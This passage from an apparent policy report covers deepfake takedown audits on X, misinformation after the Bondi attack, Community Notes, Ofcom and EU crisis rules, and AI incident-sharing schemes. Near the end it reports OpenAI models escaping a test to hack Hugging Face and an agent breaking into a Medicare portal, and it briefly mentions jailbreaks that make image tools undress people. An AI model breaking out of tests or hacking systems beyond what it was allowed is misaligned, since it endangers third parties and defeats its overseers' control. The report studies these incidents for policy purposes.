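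|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Accounts that X suspended | All 5, temporarily | None of 5 |
| Details the form required | Name, street address, link to the original | Name, official ID |

X did not reply to any of the nudity reports, despite its own rules against such images. In a pretest, reporting one post did not lead X to remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. The Take It Down Act now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find such copies.

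The contrast is too large to be chance, but the audit's effective sample is smaller than 50 posts. X removed all posts showing the same woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 copyright removals may reflect only about five decisions. All the women were young and white, the accounts were new, and the posts averaged about eight views in three weeks. X might have responded faster to a post with millions of views or a famous victim.

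X may also have been unable to verify the nudity reports, because it required an official ID and an invented woman has none. But when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too short in a pretest, X asked them for more information, and it made no such request after the nudity reports.

Copyright was never a good solution for the nurse anyway. She does not own the copyright in a picture that her colleague made. X also forwards the name and street address on a copyright notice to the person who posted the image, so a victim who files one could give her home address to her harasser.

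Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since the US duty began. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* comes closest. Indicator's reporters checked the forms of 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the new law. The reporters found no way to report on Bluesky without an account, although the FTC had told companies that the law also protects people who don't have one.

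This is useful for someone looking for the right form, but Indicator did not test whether the platforms removed anything. X had a form in 2024 as well. A repeat of the 2024 audit would take a few weeks and would show whether X now treats a request under the new law like a copyright notice. If it ignored another 25 reports, and the FTC counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be:

25 × $53,088 = $1,327,200

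That is a small sum for a company of X's size, so the deterrent depends on the FTC acting on many complaints at once.

### The same copyright law on other websites

Li, the audit's lead author, concluded that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The audit supports this for X, but *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the same copyright law worked badly across the wider web.

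Researchers tracked 70,502 links from 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images for about two months. Websites had removed only 4% within 48 hours and less than half after 60 days. The researchers used software to check whether each address still responded, so they may have missed some cases where the picture was gone but the page remained. Most of the notices also came from performers protecting commercial material, so the delays may not be typical for private victims. Even so, 4% in two days is far below 100% in 25 hours.

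The most likely explanation is the kind of website. X is a large American company with staff who process copyright notices every day. Among non-commercial notices, the researchers found that the most frequently reported sites were smaller ones. Many hosts are also outside the United States, where an American notice carries little weight. The Take It Down Act will probably run into the same problem. It may well change how X or Reddit responds, but a site that exists to humiliate people and has no US assets has little to fear from the FTC.

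*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a study of deepfake forums, describes one that honours no removal requests. Closing such a community has limited benefit because its content tends to move to other platforms, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026).

For these sites, search engines may be the better target, because they can keep the picture out of the results when a patient or a new employer searches for the nurse's name. That makes Google's decision to use StopNCII's fingerprints more valuable than another small platform joining.

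### Is 48 hours fast enough?

Forty-eight hours is too slow for a picture that is going viral. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. These figures are not specific to intimate images, but they suggest that a platform could meet the 48-hour deadline and still remove a picture after most of its audience had seen it.

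The most famous post in the Taylor Swift case stayed up for about 17 hours and drew roughly 45 million views. If X had received a valid request in the first minute, the new law would have allowed it 48 hours to remove the post, about 31 hours more than it took.

Images also stay online before anyone requests their removal. In the audit, the posts had been up for at least ten days when the researchers reported them, and X had not removed them on its own. A victim may take as long to find out that a picture exists. The deadline starts only when she requests removal, and it starts again for each new picture, so it would have been almost useless against the hundreds of thousands of images a day that Grok was posting.

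The deadline helps much more in ordinary cases. Intimate images of private individuals often stay online for years, and they can do harm whenever someone searches for the victim's name, long after the first burst of attention. Removing the images after two days instead of never would help the nurse enormously, even if it would have done little for Swift.

A shorter deadline for images that are spreading fast would narrow the gap. Platforms already count views, so a rule could require them to hide a reported image within a few hours once its views pass a set number, and still allow the full 48 hours for the final decision. A mistake also does less harm when the platform can restore the post the next day.

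### False reports and lawful images

The main objection to fast removal is that platforms will delete lawful images without checking. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The law shields platforms that follow the removal process from liability if they take down an image that turns out to be lawful, but ignoring a valid request can cost them $53,088. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". She is especially worried about reports that target trans people, political speech, and sex workers who have published their own images by choice.

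Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but the remark didn't reassure the law's critics.

Supporters can reply that the law covers a narrow category of images. A reviewer can usually see within seconds that a cartoon of a president or a picture of a mayor in handcuffs is not an intimate image. Anyone requesting removal must also sign the request and state a good-faith belief that there was no consent. This reply works fairly well for political speech but poorly for sex workers, because a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether it was published with consent.

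In the audit, X ignored all 25 nudity reports, which is the failure the law is supposed to correct. But it removed all 25 posts reported under copyright and suspended the accounts, even though the complainants were invented and their addresses were randomly generated. If X handles requests under the new law the same way, real victims will get quick help, but people will also be able to silence performers with false requests.

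Platforms could reduce this risk by notifying the person who posted the image, hiding it while a reviewer looks at the evidence, and restoring it if the request was false. Unlike copyright law, this law doesn't give the poster a formal right to contest a removal, so these safeguards depend on each company. Platforms could also help by publishing how many requests they received, granted and later reversed, since nobody can tell how common wrongful removals are without those numbers.

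Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the government, particularly X. The lack of any known case against a platform does not yet support or contradict this prediction.

### Encrypted services and closed groups

StopNCII doesn't cover encrypted messaging services, where the company can't see the pictures. The US removal duty extends to messaging platforms, and critics fear that it will push them to weaken encryption. But the wording gives companies a plausible defence. A company must remove an image that the victim has helped it locate and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. Searching messages it can't open seems unlikely to count as a reasonable effort, though no court has ruled on this.

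An exemption for encrypted messages would protect everyone's privacy, but victims would have to rely on recipients to report the images. People who join a group to trade such images are unlikely to report them. Indicator also reports that many fakes circulate in private groups as disappearing messages, so the victim may never have a link to include in a removal request or a copy to fingerprint.

In August 2024, journalists exposed South Korean Telegram groups in which users shared sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and other women they knew. Many groups were organised by school or university. The newspaper Hankyoreh reported that one channel, with about 220,000 members, used a bot to turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures. In early September, South Korea's internet content regulator said Telegram had apologised and removed 25 videos at the regulator's request.

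Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption for group chats, so it could have compared the pictures with a database of fingerprints. But it did not take part in StopNCII and was still missing from SWGfL's list of partners in late 2025. It was also not among the 15 companies that received the FTC chairman's letter.

Matching would have caught only part of the abuse, because the bot kept making new pictures and most victims had no access to the groups. Telegram could have done more by shutting down the bot, which would not have required reading anyone's messages.

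## Fake images after the Sydney attack and the rules for crises

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Over the next few days, AI-generated images and chatbot errors spread alongside real footage and news reports. Most of these falsehoods were probably lawful, so platforms had to decide for themselves whether to remove them, label them or do nothing.

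### A wounded man and a rescuer

A bullet grazed the head of the lawyer Arsen Ostrovsky, who then gave television interviews at the scene with blood on his face. A fake picture showed a make-up artist painting blood on a smiling man who looked like him. People shared it as evidence that he was an actor and the attack was staged, according to AAP FactCheck's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*.

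Ahmed al-Ahmed, an unarmed bystander, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. A website with a name much like that of a real Australian news outlet instead credited an IT specialist called Edward Crabtree. It is unclear whether AI wrote the article, but xAI's chatbot Grok repeated the story as fact.

The times below come from Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*, Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* and Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*.

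| | Picture of Ostrovsky | Crabtree story |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | By Monday, hour unknown | Sunday, between about 6:45 and 11 p.m. |
| Reach | Viral for two days, no reliable view count | No view count, but X users wrote 358 notes on the dispute in three days |
| First known debunking | Tuesday | About 11 p.m. on Sunday |
| Label or removal | None reported | A false rating in Meta's fact-checking scheme, no removal reported |
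| Correction by the AI company | None reported from Google, whose tool made or edited the picture | Grok's answers improved gradually, without an explanation from xAI |

The picture of Ostrovsky should have been easy to identify as AI-generated. It still carried SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, when Gizmodo tested it on Tuesday. Since November, anyone had been able to check for it by asking Google's chatbot, Gemini. But many people asked other chatbots. Grok told a user on Monday that the picture showed no signs of AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot also called it real when Gizmodo asked them, and some people on X posted ChatGPT's answers as proof.

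Specialised detectors gave conflicting results. A tool that Gizmodo calls SiteEngine put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 9%, while The Quint, an Indian news site, got 97% from SightEngine, presumably the same tool. The two outlets may have tested different versions, since many copies lacked the background, which contained the melted cars and deformed hands. A moderator who relied on such a score could have judged the image real or fake.

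If X had read the watermark at upload, it could have labelled the picture within seconds. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that X was labelling images from Google's generator in September 2026, so a similar picture might get a label today. In December 2025, Ostrovsky had to deny the story himself. He wrote on Tuesday that he had seen the images while waiting for surgery. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published its own check, *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025), a day later.

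### A chatbot that was behind the news

The Crabtree story remained an open question for a much shorter time. Al-Ahmed disarmed the attacker at about 6:45 p.m., and footage of it was on X about an hour later. By about 11 p.m., the broadcaster 7News had named him, and experts had identified the website as a fake. The website's owner had registered the domain that day with an address in Reykjavik, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

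Information Age dates Grok's first error to early Monday, hours after the correct name was available. Grok also described the real footage of al-Ahmed as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. X users attached a note calling that answer misleading, according to AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. Users corrected Grok repeatedly and its answers improved, though it still sometimes named Crabtree. Geo News' *Bondi Beach shooting* reported that a later Grok reply attributed the mix-up to viral posts.

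When Information Age asked xAI how the errors had happened, the company sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". So it is unclear whether xAI changed anything. Grok draws heavily on posts on X, and it may have found more accurate ones as the hours passed. In that case, nothing would stop it from making the same kind of mistake in the first hours after the next attack.

Published corrections help chatbots, but not reliably. In a separate test, Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its fact-checks. Grok and one Gemini model used a fact-check to correct their answers about fake pictures of Earth, but two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers. Grok also corrected an error about New York's mayor but then made a new error. A company could reduce the risk by having its chatbot refuse to identify people in breaking news for a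 few hours, which would inconvenience users very little.

### A fake announcement with a true detail

Another video used fake footage of Chris Minns, the premier of New South Wales, announcing that one of the gunmen was an Indian national. 1News' *Fake hero, AI lies* (2025) calls this detail "then-unconfirmed", which suggests that it later proved correct. A platform that checked only whether the claim was true might have left a forged government announcement online. Meta and YouTube's rules against impersonation, which they applied to the fake Catherine Connolly report, avoid this problem because Minns never said the words.

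Some of the fakes seem to have had no political purpose. AAP FactCheck's *Fake news pages share AI image of wounded Bondi cop* traced an AI picture of an injured police officer to several Facebook pages operated from Vietnam. Such pages use these pictures to send people to websites full of ads and scams. Removing the pages or blocking their links would hurt the operators more than taking down one picture.

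### Why GIFCT's database did not cover the fakes

GIFCT listed the Sydney attack as an Incident Advisory, which doesn't open its database to the attackers' footage. Two days later, it activated a Perpetrator Content Incident for an attack near Moscow. The difference suggests that GIFCT knew of no circulating footage filmed by the Sydney gunmen.

The picture of Ostrovsky would not have qualified anyway, because the gunmen didn't make it and it neither shows nor praises violence. GIFCT could widen its criteria to cover false pictures, but it is probably right not to. Its members would struggle to agree on what is false while the facts are still coming in, and any government that wanted to suppress an embarrassing photograph would have an obvious reason to try to get it onto a shared list of "false" pictures.

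Fingerprints would have worked fairly well on the picture because people were copying one file instead of generating new ones, although the cropped copies might have gone undetected. GIFCT could also have helped without the database. It already shares information about attacks with its members, so it could have told them that the picture carried Google's watermark and let each decide what to do. X would not have received the message because it was no longer a member.

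### How users write corrections on X

For lawful falsehoods X relies mainly on Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections that appear under a post. Meta and TikTok have since imitated it. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, describe roughly this process:

1. A contributor writes a note explaining why a post is misleading.
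2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful or unhelpful. It needs at least five ratings before X considers showing it.
3. Software compares how the raters have voted on other notes. It displays the note only if enough people who usually disagree both find it helpful.
4. The status can change as more ratings come in, and X locks it after two weeks.

The third step makes it hard for one political camp to put notes on the other's posts. It also takes time, because a note that one camp likes has to wait for the other camp's approval.

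Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million notes and found that those X published appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. At that pace, a false post from 7:45 p.m. on the Sunday of the Sydney attack would have received its note at about 1:30 p.m. on Wednesday. A few very slow notes may raise the average, so a typical one could be faster. The most active 10% of contributors wrote 58% of all notes, so the speed of a correction at night depends partly on whether a fairly small group of volunteers is awake.

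Most proposed notes never appear. Raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of them, a figure that seems to include agreement that a note was unhelpful. The share of posts that get a visible note is somewhat higher, because a post can attract several proposed notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 16.9% in a study of 40,078 posts. Neither figure counts misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note.

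The Sydney attack was close to an ideal case for the system. More than 11% of the notes X users wrote that day were about al-Ahmed. Indicator points out that the story had a worldwide audience, so raters had many different opinions, and that reliable sources had debunked it within hours. At the average rate of agreement, raters would have agreed on about 41 of the 358 notes, and the real number may well have been higher.

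Contributors are less helpful on political subjects, which matter most in a crisis. *Request a Note* (2025) estimates that, among posts for which users had requested a note, the odds of getting one were about 30% lower if the post was political. They were about 20% higher if it had pictures or video, which is encouraging for efforts to flag AI fakes.

Notes can also disappear after they are displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 13,202 notes, or 30.2% of those displayed. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts with media were less likely to. Some of the notes that disappeared were presumably wrong and should have disappeared, but anyone who saw the post afterwards got no correction.

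### What a note does to a post

Slaughter and colleagues recorded the views, likes, replies and reposts of their 40,078 posts every five minutes between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a blend of posts whose proposed notes X never displayed, chosen so that the blend's engagement had grown at almost the same pace until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference in engagement over the next 48 hours.

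| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ so much because the notes came late. Without a note, the average post would have had 2,234 reposts, and the note prevented 259 of them. From these figures one can work out how many reposts were still to come when the note appeared:

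```
reposts still to come without a note:  259 / 0.461 = about 562
as a share of all reposts:             562 / 2,234 = about 25%
```

Three quarters of the reposts had therefore already happened. A note that appeared at the start and had the same effect throughout would have cut the total by 46% instead of 12%.

The design is strong for a study without random assignment. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect in that hour. But X displays a note only when raters agree, so the noted posts may have been more plainly false than the comparison posts, and people might have lost interest in them sooner anyway. In X's own randomised test, users who could see the notes also liked and reposted the posts 25 to 34% less.

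Views fell much less than reposts. The average post with a note got 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without one. Everyone who saw the post after the note appeared could also read the correction, so the small drop isn't necessarily a failure. The effect was larger for posts with media, and for posts where the note's writer suspected the media had been altered.

A note doesn't seem to change what people post next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used almost 58,000 posts to compare users whose posts had a displayed note with users whose similar posts had notes that stayed hidden. It found no detectable drop in misleading posts. Users with small followings often gain followers after a note, according to research summarised in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

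### Ofcom's crisis measures step by step

Community Notes depend on volunteers noticing a problem. In June 2026, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, set out measures in its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) that rely instead on companies preparing for problems.

These measures define a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a "serious threat to public safety in the UK". It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content on the service helped cause the threat, as when online incitement leads to riots, or that the threat has caused or will cause such an increase, as when a wave of hateful posts follows a terrorist attack. The event can be local, or it can be abroad if it endangers people in the UK.

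1. The company writes a protocol in advance. It lists the warning signs that staff will monitor, such as news reports or a jump in complaints, and says who will respond and how.
2. When the company decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it deploys a response team "as soon as reasonably practicable". The team needs members senior enough to make quick decisions.
3. The team uses the methods in the protocol. It might bring in more moderators, search for keywords, check trending posts by hand or update the guidance that moderators follow.
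4. A large service also opens a dedicated channel through which the police can contact it about the crisis.
5. Once the crisis is over, or after 90 days if that comes first, the company records its key decisions and reviews whether the protocol worked.

Ofcom doesn't set a number of hours for any of this. It can ask for the final review, but companies don't have to publish it.

The measures are cheap enough that a large platform can hardly cite expense as a reason for having no such plan. Ofcom's estimates for a large service add up to between £14,400 and £47,000 for writing the protocol, training the team, setting up the police channel and reviewing one crisis. The estimates exclude the cost of moving moderators from other work.

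### Which services and harms they cover

The measures apply to services where users can see one another's content. They cover large services with at least a medium risk of one of the relevant harms, and smaller services only if the risk is high. For illegal content, these harms are terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, and foreign interference. For children, they also include abusive, hateful and violent content that may be lawful for adults. The measures do not cover search engines, and they cover AI services only if those services let users share content with one another.

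Several organisations asked Ofcom to include misinformation in these measures. It refused because its codes can only help companies meet their duties on illegal content and content harmful to children. If the Sydney attack had happened in London, a platform would probably have had to deploy its team. But the team would have had no duty under these measures to deal with the picture of Ostrovsky unless it amounted to something like illegal harassment.

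Under the new measures, a platform's clearest duty begins only once a rumour has turned into threats or incitement. This limit is awkward because Ofcom fast-tracked the measures after the riots that followed the murder of children in Southport in 2024, and one of the analyses it cites is about how online misinformation fuelled that violence.

Ofcom also left out child sexual abuse material, because it considers this a constant problem that needs routine work. That is usually true, but the flood of Grok images in January 2026 was unusual and fast. A similar incident would probably not count as a crisis, even though X needed a prepared team with the authority to switch off a feature and didn't have one.

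The measures don't require platforms to contact one another. "Information from other services about emerging threats" appears only in a list of warning signs that companies might choose to monitor, and no company has to send such information. Each company also decides separately whether there is a crisis, so the same video could set off a response on one platform on Sunday evening and on another on Tuesday.

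### Are the measures in force?

It is not clear whether Ofcom's measures have taken effect. The government put them before Parliament on 18 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology laid before Parliament* (2026). Parliament then has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*.

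Ofcom's separate measure on fingerprint matching for intimate images went to Parliament on 1 June. It came into force on 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice* (2026). On the same timetable, the crisis measures would have started in mid-October, but neither Ofcom nor the government appears to have announced a start date.

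Even when in force, they are recommendations, like the fingerprint-matching measure. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* explains that a company that follows them counts as meeting the corresponding legal duties.

### The EU's version

The EU's Digital Services Act gives authorities a more direct role. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat, take measures against it and report back. It can do so only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The companies choose the specific measures. The order lasts up to three months and can be extended once for the same length of time. Article 48 adds voluntary protocols that companies and authorities can prepare and test together.

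| | Ofcom's measures | Digital Services Act, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is a crisis | Each company, for its own service | The European Commission, on the board's recommendation |
| Type of threat | Public safety, with a link to illegal content or content harmful to children | Public security or public health |
| Search engines | Not covered | Very large ones covered |
| Written plan in advance | Recommended | Not required by this article |

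The EU's definition of a crisis could cover a pandemic, while Ofcom's would do so only if there were a direct link to illegal or harmful content. The EU's definition could also cover lawful falsehoods, because the test is whether a service contributes to the threat. But the EU's procedure starts with a recommendation from a board, so it is unlikely to help on the first evening. Ofcom's approach suits that stage better, provided the company wants to act.

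### State pressure and mistaken removals

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that the government could declare a crisis and silence its critics. Ofcom replied that only the company decides whether there is a crisis, and the measures contain no emergency powers. This answers the main fear, but ministers still have some influence. They can direct Ofcom to issue a notice requiring a company to state publicly what it is doing about a threat, and the company should take that notice into account when making its decision.

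The police channel could be a more practical concern. It exists so that officers can pass on urgent information, but they could also use it to suggest that a platform remove a lawful video of police violence. An employee may find that hard to refuse in the middle of a riot. Companies don't have to publish what the police asked for. If they released the number of requests and the outcomes after each crisis, outsiders could check for abuse without slowing the response. An order under the EU's system is easier to scrutinise because the Commission must make it public.

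Ofcom also accepts that some companies will put speed before accuracy and delete lawful posts, possibly including journalism and political speech. It considers this risk likely to be proportionate because crises are rare, but they might not be that rare. GIFCT's log lists three attacks in Britain between October 2025 and April 2026. If a company had treated each as a crisis for the full 90 days, it would have been in crisis mode for more than half the time from the first attack to early November 2026. Most crises should end much sooner, but Ofcom's argument holds only if companies stand their teams down when a crisis ends.

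After the Sydney attack, Grok dismissed the real video of al-Ahmed, and thousands of people may have believed that Ostrovsky's real injuries were make-up. A platform that rushed to act on user reports or a chatbot's opinion might have removed the real footage and left the fake image up.

Waiting also does harm, but how much depends on the falsehood. The Crabtree story denied a brave man his credit, which a correction the next morning could largely repair. If posts name the wrong person as a gunman, a crowd may go to that person's house the same night. Platforms could therefore spend the first hours of human review on posts that might get someone hurt. For a picture like the one of Ostrovsky, an immediate label based on the watermark would be enough at first.

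## How AI companies warn one another about incidents

Warnings between AI companies are voluntary, and Ofcom's crisis measures don't require platforms to warn one another. When users discover how to make abusive pictures with one image generator, the company that runs it can tell its rivals, and a few schemes exist for similar purposes. The legal duties are mostly to report to governments.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

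Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from a non-profit that large AI developers support, separately defines several terms that people use interchangeably for these exchanges. NIST's workshop slides of the same title (2026), from two days later, use the same definitions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
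|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, within a set period | While the event is going on |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company, which notifies an authority | The affected company's own teams, with outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Example for an image generator | Telling a rival about a new way around the filters | Notifying a regulator that the filters failed | Switching off photo editing |

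A company can do one of these well and still fail at another. The Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on the reports.

The Forum's account of incident response, which was not written with viral images in mind, lists lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies as possible outside helpers. It doesn't mention rival AI companies or social networks, which a provider would need to contact first when a fake is spreading.

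### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's executive director listed the same six companies to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). xAI, which develops Grok, is not a member.

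The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as people who try to break into a model or manipulate it, and the technical traces they leave;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models, improving defences and preparing incident plans. This should make members more willing to share, because a rival can't use a warning to improve its products in other ways.

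The agreement probably does not cover sexual deepfakes, because the Forum describes its scope as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. This is despite the fact that a prompt that tricks an image generator into undressing someone is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense.

Little has been published about how companies have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

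The Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. This may well be right, but the Forum has not published the number of warnings or how long any of them took. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a warning reaches the other five companies in an hour or a month. GIFCT at least publishes when it opens and closes an activation.

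### Lantern, the exchange for child abuse signals

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has run a busier exchange called Lantern since 2023. It covers only child sexual exploitation. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A company finds abuse on its own service and acts on it.
2. It uploads a signal to a shared system that Meta provides. The signal may be a web address, a fingerprint, account details, a keyword or an AI prompt, and it needs at least one tag that describes it.
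3. Other members check whether the signal leads to anything on their own services.
4. They take action only if they find a violation of their own rules. Lantern doesn't automate this step.
5. They can report back what they found.

In one case Meta shared a link to content on the file-storage service MEGA. MEGA's staff confirmed that it led to abuse material, disabled the link and closed four associated accounts. They then found more accounts and sent their details back through Lantern. A file's fingerprint alone would not have led them to the other accounts.

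At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, three of them financial institutions. Members shared 983,602 signals that year, of which 58% were web addresses and 38% were fingerprints. Only 6,941 were account details. The table compares the actions members reported with those in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Action by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
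| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other items | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by more than two thirds even though the Tech Coalition says the number of signals grew significantly. One likely reason is that members shared fewer account details. Companies also report outcomes voluntarily and are still changing how they count them, so the fall doesn't prove that Lantern became less useful. It does show that the number of signals is a poor measure of success.

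Lantern publishes no figure for how long members take to act on a signal. Only five members had connected their software to it directly, while 22 used its web interface, which probably means an employee has to look signals up. The Tech Coalition wants members to prioritise recent events, because other companies may already have dealt with older ones.

Signals about AI-generated material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All of them were web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to undressing services. Platforms were warning one another about AI tools, but AI companies were not yet contributing signals of this type. The Tech Coalition planned a group for members with AI services in 2026.

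### Reporting deadlines in California and the EU

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, sets two deadlines for reporting incidents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the initial report.

| Type of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
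|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California: imminent threat | 24 hours | Law enforcement |
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | The same |
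| EU code: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

The best-known Taylor Swift post was up for about 17 hours, so even the 24-hour deadline would have come too late. A 15-day deadline, counted from when X launched the photo-editing feature behind the Grok images, would have fallen on 13 January, one day before X announced its wider restrictions.

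Most viral fakes would not trigger a report in California. The state's law focuses on catastrophic risks, which the Assembly's analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the EU, widespread sexual fakes might qualify as serious harm to fundamental rights, depending on how the AI Office interprets the code.

The recipients of the reports are a bigger problem than the deadlines, because neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the AI Office can remove a post or change another company's model. A California report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can't obtain the reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) explained that the state would share them with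 legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

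OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face. But GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the EU's rules don't require companies to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends adding that requirement, extending reporting to near misses, and testing legal protection for companies that report early.

The Forum argues against deadlines so short that companies have to report before they understand what happened. This is a fair objection to demanding a full analysis within a day, but a warning to another company can be much shorter because the recipient mainly needs to know what to look for.

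### The late warning about Medicare

The Australian government released enough correspondence about OpenAI's breach of a government website to show how the time was spent, although the breach involved no viral content. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia.

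| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, hacks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
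| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. But the agent did retrieve non-public data, and the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it.

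OpenAI may not have known about the incident for up to 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because its security team had already recorded the incident. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company took too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A report to California within 15 days would have been faster, but it would have gone to a US office rather than an Australian one.

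The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency also had a 24-hour security centre. The delay made little difference for a data portal, because almost three months had already passed. With a viral fake, it could have taken up most of the time in which a warning was useful. Ireland's Electoral Commission reached Meta in under two hours on the night of the fake Connolly video because it had a priority channel.

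### When an abusive trend moves to another company's tool

Suppose two companies, Aster and Birch, run image generators. Users discover a prompt that makes Aster's tool undress people in photographs, and post the results on several social networks. Aster notices at hour 10 and has a working filter at hour 20. At hour 24, someone posts instructions for doing the same with Birch's tool.

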